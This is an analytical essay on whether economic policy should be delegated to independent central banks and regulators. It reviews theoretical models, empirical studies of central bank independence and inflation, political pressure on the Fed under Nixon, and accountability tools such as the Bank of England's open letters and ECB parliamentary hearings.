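$$\text{Official: } \frac{\sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{Politician: } \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}}$$

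Suppose that effort $a$ costs $a^2/2$, so that these amounts are also the levels of effort, and that luck has a standard deviation of 1. If ability has a standard deviation of only 0.5, the official's effort is 0.20 and the politician's is 0.36. If the standard deviation of ability is 2, the official's effort rises to 0.80 and the politician's falls to 0.18. When ability varies this much, a good result is strong evidence of talent, so the official works hard to produce one, while the politician's re-election depends less on effort. Officials are therefore better suited to difficult technical tasks, and politicians to tasks that most people could do if they tried.

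Redistribution complicates the choice between a politician and an official. In the model, a politician who has to divide a sum among three voters gives half each to two of them and nothing to the third, because two votes are enough to win. Those two will tolerate some laziness in return, so the politician works less hard. An official's effort does not change. If the law can require a fair division, voters who do not yet know whether they would get a share from the politician prefer the official. If the official would divide the money arbitrarily, cautious voters may prefer the politician, who has to include a majority.

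Alesina and Tabellini point to India, where one commission of independent officials and another of politicians both distribute money to the states. According to research by Stuti Khemani, the independent commission's payments were more consistent with the stated aims of fairness. This counts against a complete ban on delegating distribution. But the commission worked from criteria such as relative poverty, so somebody had already decided much of what fairness meant. Alesina and Tabellini's model also suggests that politicians will keep control of redistribution whatever voters would prefer, because it helps them get re-elected, so the fact that governments rarely delegate taxes is weak evidence that they shouldn't.

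Alesina and Tabellini's sequel on policies with several goals, *Bureaucrats or politicians?* (2008), finds that politicians do better if society's preferences are uncertain, if policies in different areas need coordination, or if the losers need compensation. For instance, a minister who closes coal mines can also pay for retraining, while an energy regulator usually cannot. Officials do better if politicians are short-sighted or cannot commit to a policy, or if interest groups have a lot at stake.

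Maskin and Tirole, in *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), focus on pandering, or choosing a policy because it is popular rather than because it is right. Suppose voters must choose between two policies on two occasions, and the more popular one is right 60 percent of the time. Officials know which is right, but only 80 percent of them share the public's aims, and the rest will choose the wrong policy if they can. The table gives the expected number of correct decisions.

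| Who decides | Correct decisions out of two |
|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 1.2 |
| Politician desperate for re-election, where voters learn the results too late | 1.4 |
| Official who never faces re-election | 1.6 |
| Politician desperate for re-election, where voters usually learn the results in time | 1.8 |

Politicians make the right choice before an election, whatever their own aims, if voters usually learn the results in time. If voters learn the results too late, politicians make the popular choice before the election and follow their own judgement afterwards. Interest rates affect inflation slowly, which is an argument for letting officials set them. Politicians also have less reason to pay for expert research, since an opinion poll is enough for pandering. Officials may also protect minorities better when the majority wants something that would seriously harm a minority.

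However, Maskin and Tirole would leave the most important decisions to politicians, because those who care about their legacy are less likely to pander on a question such as whether to go to war. They would also give unelected officials less discretion than politicians, because a politician's bad decision helps voters choose whom to remove, but voters cannot remove an official. This supports Tucker's narrow mandates, though for a different reason from his.

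The result also depends on whom the government appoints. If only half of the appointed officials shared the public's aims, they would make one correct decision out of two, fewer than the voters would. Adolph's finding that central bankers from finance prefer higher interest rates therefore matters for the quality of decisions as well as for diversity.

### What elected governments and citizens could accept

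Van 't Klooster thinks that whether to delegate is itself a political question for elected governments and their voters, so he offers no checklist for answering it. He starts from a presumption that governments should control economic policy, because elections give them a mandate, parties bring them information from many parts of society, and the next election makes them pay attention to people's interests. A government may still delegate if this serves its wider economic aims, but it has to justify the decision publicly.

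Justifying central bank independence requires comparing what the government gives up with what it gains. The government gives up little if the central bank does roughly what the government would have done anyway, but more if it wants cheap loans for green investment and the central bank will not provide them. To show what it gains, the government should be able to explain what good monetary policy is and why officials will produce more of it.

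Before 2008, defenders of central bank independence could say that almost everyone wanted stable prices and that central bankers had the patience and technical knowledge to deliver them. Van 't Klooster takes no position on whether this argument was ever sufficient, but thinks it fails now that central banks have larger powers. Training in monetary economics does not prepare officials to choose which companies or countries to help. Officials who worry about inequality also have to present their concern as one about price stability, which hides their reasoning from the public.

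This approach gives governments more freedom than Tucker's. A government could delegate on a question that still divided voters, provided it had a good case and its opponents could campaign to reverse the decision. But the government would itself judge whether its case was good, and a government that wanted to escape blame could easily find a respectable public reason for delegating.

In *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that democracy requires ways for people to contest what a government does, as well as elections. He says that few of us would call a country democratic if it had fair elections but no viable opposition or independent courts. In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), he argues that electoral interests can distort politicians' deliberation even when they care about the whole community. For example, a party that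 draws constituency boundaries can help itself win the next election. Pettit (2024) therefore includes courts, electoral commissions, statistics offices and central banks in a wider system of popular control.

The argument is strongest where politicians would otherwise judge their own performance or set the rules of their own elections. A statistics office that measures unemployment protects voters' ability to hold a government to account. A central bank does this only indirectly, by preventing a boom timed for an election, and its decisions affect people's incomes much more than a statistics office's do. Interest rates may also be harder to contest than electoral boundaries, which people can often challenge in court.

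Another approach judges unelected bodies by the reasons they give. Fjørtoft (2023), in *Inductive Risk and the Legitimacy of Non-Majoritarian Institutions*, cites the political theorist Erik Oddvar Eriksen for the idea that an institution is legitimate if people deliberating rationally could be expected to accept its directives. An agency can meet this standard without elections, but presumably only if outsiders can examine and challenge its reasons.

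Those reasons will include values as well as facts. Fjørtoft explains why using the argument from inductive risk, which comes from the philosophy of science. Evidence is never complete, so experts have to decide which mistakes they would rather risk. If a supervisor doubts a bank's loans, ordering the bank to raise capital may reduce lending unnecessarily, while waiting may leave taxpayers paying for a rescue. For any given evidence, making one mistake less likely makes the other more likely, and economics alone cannot determine which is worse. Fjørtoft concludes that an institution needs more democratic guidance on values as its decisions become more uncertain and its mistakes more serious.

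This makes Tucker's ban on big value choices a matter of degree. It also suggests that good reasons are not enough for the most serious decisions. A central bank could explain clearly why it had accepted higher unemployment to reduce inflation, and voters could understand the explanation and still want a different balance.

### Who decides that a purpose is settled

Tucker admits that there is no neat line between politics and administration, and that only politics can determine what counts as political. He therefore relies on public debate in the legislature. In the United States, he also wants the courts to insist that Congress give independent agencies clear goals, but he thinks they would do so only if politicians had already accepted the principle.

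Britain's 1997 reform shows how easily a government can skip the debate. Brown announced a change that Labour had not put to voters, and Parliament passed the law only the following year. Tucker also values institutions that have lasted, so decades of public acceptance might make up for a hasty start. But people may accept an arrangement because they have never thought about it, not because they approve of it.

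Whether a purpose is settled also depends on how precisely one describes it. Nearly everyone wants low inflation, but people disagree about how many jobs to risk for it. If Tucker's conditions required agreement at that level of detail, even delegating interest-rate decisions would fail them. It passes because he bars independent bodies only from making "big" choices, and deciding which choices are big takes a lot of judgement.

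Agreement can also end. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, told Tucker in 2017 that central bank independence might no longer be justifiable in its current form. He argued that the original commitment problem mattered less because inflation was too low rather than too high, and that monetary policy had become more closely tied to government borrowing and the allocation of credit. Tucker replied that politicians would have struggled to provide enough stimulus after 2008, because low interest rates are unpopular with savers, who often vote, and that investors might have suspected a government of planning to inflate away its debts. High inflation returned in 2021, which weakened the first part of Summers's argument but not the second.

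Under Tucker's scheme, the legislature should then amend or repeal the agency's mandate. But ending an arrangement may take more agreement than keeping it. If half of Congress wanted the Fed to put more weight on employment and half did not, the old law would stay in force and the Fed would go on choosing how much weight to give it. Tucker's conditions cover when to delegate, but not how much disagreement should end the delegation.

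Few existing agencies fully meet these conditions. The Bank of England's interest rate committee comes close because it has a numerical target and its members have equal votes, but ministers choose nearly all of them and the outside members serve only three-year terms. Congress has not ranked the Fed's goals, and Money and Banking notes that the Fed has no measurable standard for financial stability. Money and Banking still finds the case for the Fed's independence compelling, but calls for clearer rules for emergency lending and tighter limits on tools that affect distribution.

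American financial regulators do worse. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees stock and bond markets, has to protect investors, keep markets fair and efficient, and help companies raise money. Tucker noted that the chair appointed by the first Trump administration planned to shift the emphasis to helping companies raise money, which required no new law. Tucker does not count the SEC as fully independent, because Congress approves its budget every year, and he thinks this is right for a body that trades off such different values. But the SEC also helps to prevent financial crises, a task that needs more insulation from politics. Money and Banking suggests separating this task from the others, as Britain did in 2012.

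Tucker's clearest example of excessive delegation is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the financial crisis to protect borrowers and other customers of financial companies. It had a single director, vague objectives and money from the Fed that Congress did not have to approve each year. Its policies nevertheless changed sharply after the 2016 election, when the president's budget director became acting head. In 2020 the Supreme Court allowed presidents to dismiss the director at will, which gave an elected politician more control over the bureau but left its objectives vague.

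## Whether independence produces better results

Tucker's conditions, like most arguments for delegation, assume that insulated officials do at least part of the job better than politicians would. Economists can test this for central banks by comparing inflation across many countries and decades, but it is harder to tell whether independence caused the differences they find.

### The early correlations

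In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Larry Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland, whose central banks were the most independent, had average inflation of about 3 percent a year. Spain and New Zealand, whose central banks were among the least independent, averaged between 7 and 9 percent. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, so countries seemed able to keep inflation low without losing growth or jobs.

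The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* describes two problems with treating such a correlation as causal. Causation could run the other way, since a country that already values stability may create an independent central bank. An influential group that dislikes inflation could also cause both the bank's independence and the low inflation. In that case, copying Germany's central bank law would not give another country Germany's inflation rate.

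The economist Adam Posen thought this group was the financial industry. A bank that has lent money at a fixed rate loses when inflation reduces the value of the repayments, so banks have a reason to defend both the central bank and its policy. When Posen accounted for the financial industry's opposition to inflation, legal independence explained little. Others have made a similar argument about the general public. Many Germans knew what the hyperinflation of 1923 had done to people's savings, and might have punished any government that let prices rise quickly, whoever set interest rates.

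In 1997 Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron tested central banks' legal independence against several other explanations for inflation and also found that it mattered little. Openness to trade and governments' need for revenue mattered more. Both fit the theory of inflation bias, because they change how much a government gains from inflation. Surprise inflation tends to weaken the currency and make imports more expensive, which hurts most in a country that imports a lot. A government that struggles to collect taxes gains more from creating money.

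Japan is an awkward case for the legal indices. Its central bank was among the least independent in the world by law, but it kept prices stable for years before the law changed in the late 1990s. The Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* argues that the bank was much more independent in practice than on paper. This may be true, but the theory that independence keeps inflation low can't be tested if researchers can decide how independent a bank was after seeing its inflation rate.

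Berger, de Haan and Eijffinger (2001) reviewed these challenges and still found the link between independence and lower inflation "quite robust". But a robust correlation can still have another cause, so researchers needed to see what happened when a country changed its law.

### Inflation after a change in the law

In *Long run inflation*, Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025) used Romelli's index of central bank laws for 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. They estimate that moving from the bottom quarter of the index to the top quarter would eventually lower inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in an advanced economy and about 10.3 points in a developing country.

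Most of this effect takes years to appear, because one year's inflation influences the next year's wages and prices. Suppose a reform directly lowers inflation by $b$ points each year, and a fraction $\rho$ of any change in inflation carries over to the following year. The total effect eventually reaches

$$\frac{b}{1-\rho}$$

If $b$ is 0.5, inflation ends up 2.5 points lower when $\rho$ is 0.8 and 5 points lower when $\rho$ is 0.9, so a small error in measuring persistence can double the estimate. As a check, Athanasopoulos and colleagues estimated the effect separately for each year after a reform and found similar effects.

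Following the same country over time answers part of Posen's objection, because an attitude that never changes cannot explain why inflation fell after a reform. But attitudes do change, and a government elected to end high inflation may rewrite the central bank law, cut its deficit and open the economy to trade within a few years. Inflation would then fall even if the law had contributed nothing. This problem is of particular concern for the large estimate in developing countries, where officials are also more likely to ignore the law.

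Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, tried to deal with this problem by using reforms in neighbouring countries. Romelli had found that countries tend to copy their neighbours' central bank laws. If a government strengthens its central bank because its neighbours did, its own inflation is less likely to be the reason. The researchers therefore studied the part of each country's reforms that could be predicted from its neighbours' reforms.

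*Why central bank independence matters* (2025), a post on the ECB's blog, reports that an increase of 0.20 in the index, the average change from reforms between 1990 and 2020, raised credibility by 6 percent after ten years. The researchers measured credibility by how close inflation came to its target rather than by what people believed, because data on expectations are scarce in many developing countries. The result therefore suggests that independent banks come closer to their targets, but it does not show whether they do so because people trust them, as the theory of credible commitment claims.

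The size of the effect is uncertain. In a policy brief on the same research, Jung and colleagues put it at almost 15 percent for what they describe as a one-percentage-point increase in the index. Using neighbours' reforms also has a weakness, because countries in the same region often share trading partners and lenders and face similar energy prices. Inflation could therefore fall across the region for reasons unrelated to central bank laws.

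The effect also depends on the country. Jung and colleagues found it in democracies but found no significant effect in autocracies, where a ruler can presumably ignore the law. It was larger where government debt exceeded 90 percent of GDP, as one would expect, since such governments have more to gain from inflation. It was weak or absent in countries that had adopted an inflation target. A public target may partly substitute for legal independence, although most of these countries already had fairly independent central banks.

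Some research still finds no effect. Marginal Revolution's *What matters for central banks?* (2025) quotes a study of 37 advanced economies in which the overall quality of a country's institutions predicted its central bank's performance, while independence made no significant difference. A chart in EconoFact's *The Erosion of Central Bank Independence* (2025) shows lower inflation between 2000 and 2023 in countries with more effective governments. A country with honest courts and competent tax officials may also have a good central bank law, so the law could easily get too much credit. However, many advanced economies have shared the ECB since 1999, so independence cannot explain differences in inflation among them.

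On balance, this research favours independence. *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* (Eijffinger and de Haan, 2026) reports that most of the recent studies of changes in the law associate greater independence with lower inflation. The IMF's *Strengthen Central Bank Independence to Protect the World Economy* (2024) cites a study that found the same pattern in 17 Latin American central banks over the past 100 years. But these studies mostly rely on legal indices, which do not show whether a governor gave in to informal pressure from a finance minister.

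### Political pressure and changes of governor

Carola Binder looked for reports of political pressure on 118 central banks in the 2010s. In an average year, about one bank in ten faced pressure, including some with strong legal protection. Politicians rarely asked for higher interest rates. Binder found that inflation tended to be higher and more persistent when reports of pressure increased, but politicians may press central banks harder when the economy is already in trouble.

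Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, examined all 132 changes of governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024. They set aside the changes that followed normal procedures and showed no sign of political friction or favouritism. All three then read news reports about the rest to decide why the old governor had left or why the government had chosen the new one. They classified 38 percent of all 132 changes as politically motivated.

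Political changes of governor were much more common in emerging markets (48 percent) than in advanced economies (13 percent). In four emerging markets they made up at least three-quarters of the total, while 11 of the 28 economies had none. Where most changes were political, forecasters expected long-term inflation to exceed the official target by about one percentage point. Legal independence, as scored by the index, had almost no relationship with how often governments made political changes.

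Forecasters also expected political appointees to respond less to inflation. When they raised their inflation forecast by one percentage point, they raised their interest rate forecast by about 0.73 points under a routine appointee and about 0.5 under a political one.

To estimate cause and effect, Bolhuis and colleagues compared countries where a government had just announced a political change of central bank governor with countries that had no change of governor around that time. They accounted for earlier trends in inflation, growth, interest rates and exchange rates. Over the two years after a political change, interest rates fell, while inflation and economic growth rose. This fits the theory well, since unexpected inflation should raise output for a while.

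The new governor's views made a large difference. The researchers called governors unorthodox if they favoured unconventional tools or were willing to coordinate with the government on its finances. After a political change that brought in an unorthodox governor, long-term inflation expectations rose by 0.5 to 1 percentage point within two years. When the new governor was orthodox, expectations did not change, and the rise in actual inflation was too small to distinguish from zero. Some of the damage may therefore come from the policies these governments wanted, which they might have pursued in other ways if they had been unable to replace the governor.

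Deciding which changes were political also required judgement. One of them came in 2023, when Argentina's president-elect, Javier Milei, chose an ally, although he had campaigned on ending inflation. Only five of the 50 political changes were in advanced economies, so the study provides little evidence about what would happen in a country such as Britain.

### Nixon, Burns and the price level

The most detailed evidence for a rich democracy is in Drechsel's *Political Pressure on the Fed* (2026). Drechsel went through the daily schedules of American presidents from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 meetings, calls and other contacts with Fed officials. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six.

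Counting contacts is not enough, because a recession could explain both a president's call to the Fed's chair and a later cut in interest rates. Drechsel therefore needed a period when contacts had increased for political reasons, and chose the second half of 1971.

Nixon believed that a weak economy and tight monetary policy had contributed to his defeat in the 1960 election. In 1970 he made Arthur Burns, a friend and former adviser, chair of the Fed. At the swearing-in, Nixon joked that he respected Burns's independence but hoped Burns would independently conclude that "my views are the ones that should be followed". In the second half of 1971, with an election a year away, the two were in contact 34 times. Burns wrote in his diary that the president had sent him a stern letter urging him to expand the money supply. That December, on a secretly recorded call, Nixon asked an adviser whether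 they had pushed Burns on the money supply as far as they could.

The votes of Burns's colleagues suggest that policy was unusually loose, though his diary does not prove that he gave in. Before the 1972 election, 20 of the 22 dissenting votes on the Fed's rate-setting committee were for tighter policy. Between the election and Nixon's resignation, 12 of 17 were for easier policy. The economists Christina and David Romer had earlier estimated that in the last quarter of 1971 the Fed eased policy by more than 1.5 percentage points beyond what economic conditions could explain.

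Drechsel built this episode into a statistical model that tracks contacts, interest rates, prices, output, government spending and the deficit each quarter. The model predicts each of these from past values and attributes any difference from the prediction to unexpected shocks. Drechsel defined political pressure as a shock that increases contacts, lowers interest rates and raises prices at first, and that explains more of the jump in contacts in late 1971 than all the other shocks combined. Drechsel kept only the versions of the model that met these conditions and used them to estimate how political pressure affected the economy over the following years.

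Ten extra contacts in a quarter lowered interest rates by about one percentage point and left prices about 4 percent higher after several years. Half as much pressure as Nixon applied, or 17 contacts over six months, would therefore raise prices by about 6.8 percent ($1.7 \times 4$) over a decade. That is substantial, but American prices doubled between 1971 and 1981, so most of that inflation had other causes.

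Drechsel found little sign that pressure increased output or reduced unemployment, although the output estimates are imprecise and a modest gain remains possible. One explanation is that newspapers reported Nixon's dispute with Burns, and people expect more inflation when they know a president is pressuring the Fed. Professional forecasters eventually raised their inflation expectations much more after political pressure than after an ordinary interest rate cut of the same size. But they only began to do so after about three years, which should have left time for a temporary boom like the one Bolhuis and colleagues found.

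The estimates have other limits. Drechsel assumed that prices would rise for the first two quarters, so the estimates show only that the increase lasted and grew. At several points in the following years, the range with a 68 percent probability of containing the true effect is entirely above zero, but economists usually prefer a stricter test. The effect is also weaker if the model leaves out the years before 1951, when the Fed was formally less independent.

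Nixon also ended the dollar's link to gold and imposed wage and price controls in August 1971. To test whether such events could explain the result, Drechsel estimated a general inflation shock for late 1971 without using the data on contacts, and found only a brief rise in prices. When Drechsel added Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s as a second episode, the results were similar to the original results.

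The economist Robert Hetzel argues instead that Burns thought union power, rather than monetary policy, caused inflation. This resembles McCallum's view that central bankers in the 1970s were mistaken rather than tempted. Hetzel's account and the account of pressure from Nixon could both be true, since a chair who doubts that easy money causes inflation has less reason to resist a president who wants it. The Fed was independent by law throughout Nixon's presidency, so the episode also shows that legal protection may achieve little if the chair is willing to cooperate with the president.

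### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Inflation peaked in 2022 at 9.1 percent in the United States, 10.6 percent in the euro area and 11.1 percent in Britain, although all three had independent central banks with targets of 2 percent. The Fed began raising interest rates only in March of that year, and the ECB only in July.

These failures do not contradict the basic theory, under which independence lowers average inflation but need not prevent shocks. The pandemic disrupted supply chains, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy and food prices. Raising interest rates could not have increased the supply of gas. Even Rogoff's conservative central banker lets inflation rise somewhat after a bad shock to limit the damage to output.

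Rogoff himself thinks this excuses central banks too easily. In *Central Banks’ New-Old Inflationary Bias* (2024), he argues that the surge was more than a forecasting error and that most central banks are less independent than people believe. Strong demand also contributed to inflation in the United States, where employers were competing for scarce workers. The Fed could have restrained that demand sooner, but it is hard to tell from a late decision whether officials feared politicians or expected inflation to fall by itself.

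In *Navigating the 2022 Inflation Surge*, Imam and Poghosyan (2025) compared 33 countries that officially targeted inflation with 37 that did not. The targeting countries raised interest rates by more on average, but inflation fell at a similar pace in both groups. Expectations of future inflation were no better anchored in the targeting countries. This is only indirect evidence about independence, because a central bank can be independent without a formal target, as the Fed was for decades.

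In the study of 37 advanced economies that Marginal Revolution quotes, the main causes of higher inflation during the surge were a country's reliance on imports from Russia and how that reliance combined with its economic growth after the pandemic. If that is right, a country's energy supplies mattered more in 2022 than the design of its central bank.

Politicians might still have done worse. In Turkey, where the president wanted lower interest rates, inflation exceeded 80 percent in late 2022, but one extreme case cannot show what an ordinary finance minister would have done. The surge is therefore mainly evidence against the stronger claim that an independent central bank with a clear target can be relied on to keep inflation low. It is much weaker evidence on whether independence lowers inflation on average over several decades.

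### Which claims depend on legal indices

The studies of laws and the studies of political pressure have different weaknesses, so a claim is more convincing if both support it.

| Claim | Evidence from central bank laws | Evidence from political pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Independence lowers average inflation | Most studies of reforms agree, with doubts about other causes | Inflation rose after political changes of governor and after pressure on the Fed |
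| It works by changing what people expect | Weak, because the main study measures inflation rather than beliefs | Expected inflation rose in both studies |
| Low inflation costs no growth | The early correlations found no cost | Mixed: growth rose for a time after political changes of governor, but not clearly after pressure on the Fed |
| Stronger laws are enough to lower inflation | Supported in democracies but not in autocracies | Doubtful, since legal scores did not predict political changes of governor |

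The first claim has the best support. Politicians who push central banks towards lower interest rates usually get more inflation, and any gain in output seems to be temporary. The estimates of 3.7 and 10.3 percentage points and the 6 percent gain in credibility depend entirely on legal indices, so they are a less reliable guide to what a new law would achieve. When Jung and colleagues replaced the legal index with the turnover of governors, they found no significant effect on money growth or credibility, though that may only be because turnover is a flawed measure.

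The evidence also doesn't show that weakening a law that protects a central bank's independence would have an equal and opposite effect to strengthening it, and Athanasopoulos and colleagues say in a summary of their research that they cannot claim this. A central bank with a long record of low inflation might keep the public's trust for some time after losing legal protection, or it might lose that trust quickly if people took the change as a sign of what the government planned to do next.

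### Regulators

Much less evidence exists for regulators, partly because they have no equivalent of the inflation rate. A low electricity price could mean that the regulator is protecting customers well, or that companies have stopped investing and customers will suffer later.

The clearest results come from industries with large fixed assets, where the theory predicts that an independent regulator will encourage investment. John Cubbin and Jon Stern studied electricity in 28 developing countries between 1980 and 2001. Countries with better regulatory institutions, including a regulator separate from the ministry, built more generating capacity per person. But the study's measure of regulatory quality combined independence with other features, such as a regulatory law and secure funding, so it does not isolate the effect of independence.

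Independence can also matter when the government owns one of the competitors. Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman examined what telephone companies in the European Union paid to connect calls through the former monopoly's network. The former monopoly charged more where the state owned a larger share of it, but a more independent regulator reduced this effect. This supports the new competitors' fear that ministers would favour a company the state owned.

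The Bundesbank's *Central bank independence and the mandate* argues that an independent authority can overcome "inaction bias" in bank supervision. Politicians have a reason to wait before restricting risky loans, because the restrictions annoy borrowers and banks immediately, while the benefit is a crisis that never happens. The argument is plausible, but independent supervisors can also be slow to act, as the Fed's were with Silicon Valley Bank.

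Nicolò Fraccaroli and co-authors (2025) tested this using reforms to the independence of bank regulators and supervisors in 43 countries between 1999 and 2019. Reforms that increased independence were followed by a smaller share of bad loans at banks, without making the banks less efficient or profitable. As with central banks, a government that gives its supervisor more independence may also be cleaning up the banking system in other ways. Bad loans are also an imperfect measure of safety, because their share can stay low during a boom while banks take on the risks that later cause a crisis.

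Britain's Financial Services Authority was independent of ministers before the 2008 crisis but failed to stop Northern Rock and Royal Bank of Scotland from taking on too much risk. A regulator free from political instruction can still share the optimism of the industry it oversees or depend on that industry for information. For agencies such as the FTC, which pursue many kinds of misconduct, researchers have not agreed on a measure of success that would allow a similar test.

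## Whether accountability safeguards work in practice

Independent agencies sometimes fail, as many central banks did in 2021 and British bank supervisors did before 2008. Elected politicians have given up the power to instruct these agencies, so they need other ways to find out what went wrong and get it fixed. Most safeguards on central banks reveal what officials do and make them explain it, but rarely lead to consequences. Regulators face more consequences, mainly because courts can cancel their decisions.

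### A published numerical target

A numerical target lets anyone check a central bank's results. Britain's statistics office publishes the inflation rate every month, and a reader can compare it with the Bank of England's target of 2 percent. Taylor, a member of the Bank's rate-setting committee, calls the target a "clear yardstick for accountability" in the speech *Getting the right directions*.

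The comparison is much less useful for judging whether officials made good decisions. Interest rates work slowly, so today's figure reflects old decisions and whatever has happened since. In *The MPC's remit and trade-off management*, Harrison and Waldron (2026) call the Treasury's instructions an "incomplete contract" because they leave the committee to choose $\lambda$, the weight on output in the earlier model. Mark Carney, then the governor, suggested in 2017 that a value of 0.25 roughly matched the committee's past behaviour.

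A simple version of their model shows why outsiders cannot read this weight off the inflation rate. Suppose a shock such as dearer energy would push inflation $u$ points above target if output stayed at its normal level, and each 1 percent of lost output lowers inflation by $\kappa$ points. The committee does best to choose

$$\text{overshoot} = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\kappa^2}\,u \qquad\qquad \text{lost output} = \frac{\kappa}{\lambda+\kappa^2}\,u$$

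Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.5. A committee with a $\lambda$ of 0.25 that faces a shock of 4 points will accept an overshoot of 2 points and a 4 percent loss of output. A committee with a $\lambda$ of 1 that faces a shock of 2.5 points will also accept an overshoot of 2 points, but a loss of only 1 percent. Both miss the target by the same amount, although the second puts four times as much weight on output. Observers could tell them apart by the lost output, but economists can only estimate it and may revise their estimates for years.

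### Why financial stability is harder to check

Monetary policy is still much easier to monitor than the other main task of central banks, preventing financial crises. In *Central bank independence – in need of further thinking*, a talk at Columbia University in April 2026, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey argues that no single number can capture financial stability, because it is the absence of problems that can take many forms. A central bank succeeds at this task when no crisis happens, but a decade without one is weak evidence of good supervision. Wilkins (2026), an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, also contrasts the two tasks and describes the goals of monetary policy as "measurable".

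Bailey adds that financial stability policy works through many separate rules, each of which affects particular firms. A bank that must hold more capital knows which rule is costing it money and can lobby against it. That rule may not be essential, even if the set as a whole is. An interest rate affects everyone, so fewer groups have a specific decision to fight. Financial rules also overlap with legislation, which draws ministers into disputes between the central bank and the industry.

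In Bailey's experience, lobbying grows as memories of the last crisis fade. This happens in good times, when supervisors should be building up banks' defences, so the pressure to relax the rules is greatest when relaxing them is most dangerous. The public can cite a missed inflation target as evidence against such pressure, but supervisors have no comparable figure.

Bailey suggests bringing both tasks under one objective, the value of money. Monetary policy would protect what a pound can buy, and financial stability policy would ensure that a pound in one bank is worth the same as a pound in another. This would explain the Bank's purpose more clearly, but it probably wouldn't make the Bank much easier to monitor, because deposits at a badly run bank usually keep their full value until shortly before it fails. Bailey also leaves open whether the definition is broad enough, since much lending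 now takes place outside banks.

### The annual remit and the open letters

At least once a year, the Treasury must send the Bank of England a letter, called the remit, saying what price stability means and what the government's economic policy is. The chancellor can use it to change the target in public. If inflation moves more than 1 percentage point above or below the target, the governor has to write an open letter to the chancellor, and another after three months if inflation is still that far away.

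HM Treasury's *HMT open letters between the Governor of the Bank of England* lists what the governor must explain: why inflation moved, what the committee is doing about it, how long inflation should take to return to target, and how the committee has traded off inflation against output. The chancellor's reply is also public. According to Harrison and Waldron, this exchange can open to scrutiny the committee's implied choice of $\lambda$, the relative weight it gives to inflation and output.

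The system began in 1997, but no letter was required until April 2007, when the governor, Mervyn King, wrote the first after inflation reached 3.1 percent. Bayesian Heresy's *Central Banker to Treasurer with love* (2007) reproduces part of it. The Bank of England lists 25 exchanges about inflation between June 2008 and December 2020, and later ones bring the total since 2007 to about 40. Some were about inflation that was too low, as in 2015, when prices hardly rose.

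No governor has lost the job over these letters, and the target has stayed at 2 percent. King wrote the first letter and began a second term the following year. Governors now serve a single eight-year term, so a chancellor can no longer respond to poor results by refusing to reappoint them.

Chancellors' replies are usually mild. In September 2025, when inflation was at 3.8 percent, HM Treasury (2025) acknowledged the Bank's reasons for a "temporary increase" and welcomed its progress on underlying prices and wages. The former Conservative minister John Redwood complains in *The Bank of England writes another letter* that chancellors often agree with the governor and add whatever emphasis suits them. He also objects that neither side mentioned their joint decision to create so much money and buy so many bonds. A chancellor who approved the purchases cannot easily question them.

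The requirement to write letters may do more good than the letters themselves, because a committee that knows it will have to defend its timetable in public has a reason to choose a defensible one. This effect is hard to measure because nobody knows what the committee would have done without the requirement.

### Parliamentary hearings

At hearings, legislators can question central bankers in person, including about matters that officials would rather leave out of a letter. Hearings also attract press attention. *Bank of England media coverage is an 'effective' additional channel for accountability* (2023) reports that news coverage of the Bank rises and falls with parliamentary hearings and the Bank's own speeches, and focuses more on policy decisions in turbulent times.

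*Political Voice on Monetary Policy* (Ferrara, Masciandaro and colleagues, 2022) examines what members of the European Parliament (MEPs) ask about when they question the ECB's president at quarterly hearings. The study covers 1,911 speeches by 221 MEPs, taken from transcripts of 81 hearings from 1999 to 2019, and excludes remarks by the president and the committee's chair. A statistical model sorted the speeches into 11 topics based on which words tended to appear together.

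Ferrara and colleagues grouped the topics by how closely they matched the ECB's mandate. The first group covered its primary mission of stable prices and included interest rates, inflation and bond buying. The second included banking supervision and rescue programmes for governments. The third covered matters outside the mandate, such as which countries should join the euro. Attention to the second group grew during the euro crisis. Attention to the third peaked in 2003 and 2004, when the EU was about to admit ten countries and France and Germany were breaking EU limits on deficits.

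MEPs' choice of topics varied more by country than by party, so the researchers tested whether economic conditions at home explained it. They compared MEPs at the same hearing and accounted for lasting differences between countries and parties. MEPs spent less of their time on price stability when unemployment in their country was higher. The model predicts that an MEP spends more than 20 percent of their time on it when unemployment at home is below 6 percent, and less than 17 percent when it is above 12 percent. Inflation at home had no clear effect.

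Bocconi University's *It Takes Two to Tango* concludes that MEPs have been asking the wrong questions, because they neglect the ECB's main task of keeping prices stable and focus on their own countries. This seems too harsh, since employment is among the ECB's secondary aims and voters elect MEPs partly to raise concerns about jobs. Inflation was below 2 percent for much of the period, so MEPs often had little reason to ask about high prices. The effect of unemployment on their questions is fairly small, and it disappears in years when the MEP's country was in a banking crisis.

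A more serious problem is that the questions make conflicting demands. If a Spanish MEP asks for more jobs and a German MEP asks for lower inflation, the ECB's president can answer both without changing policy. The Parliament cannot give the ECB instructions, and the study does not test whether the questions affected the bank's decisions.

National legislatures have similar weaknesses. Ferrara and colleagues cite Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey's research on the Fed's hearings in Congress from 1976 to 2008, which found that members had little interest in the technical side of monetary policy and preferred to discuss matters that would impress their constituents. But Ferrara and colleagues also cite a comparison of hearings in the euro area, Britain and the United States, which found that politicians became more critical when inflation was further from the central bank's aim. Legislators therefore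 respond to poor results, even if they ask few technical questions.

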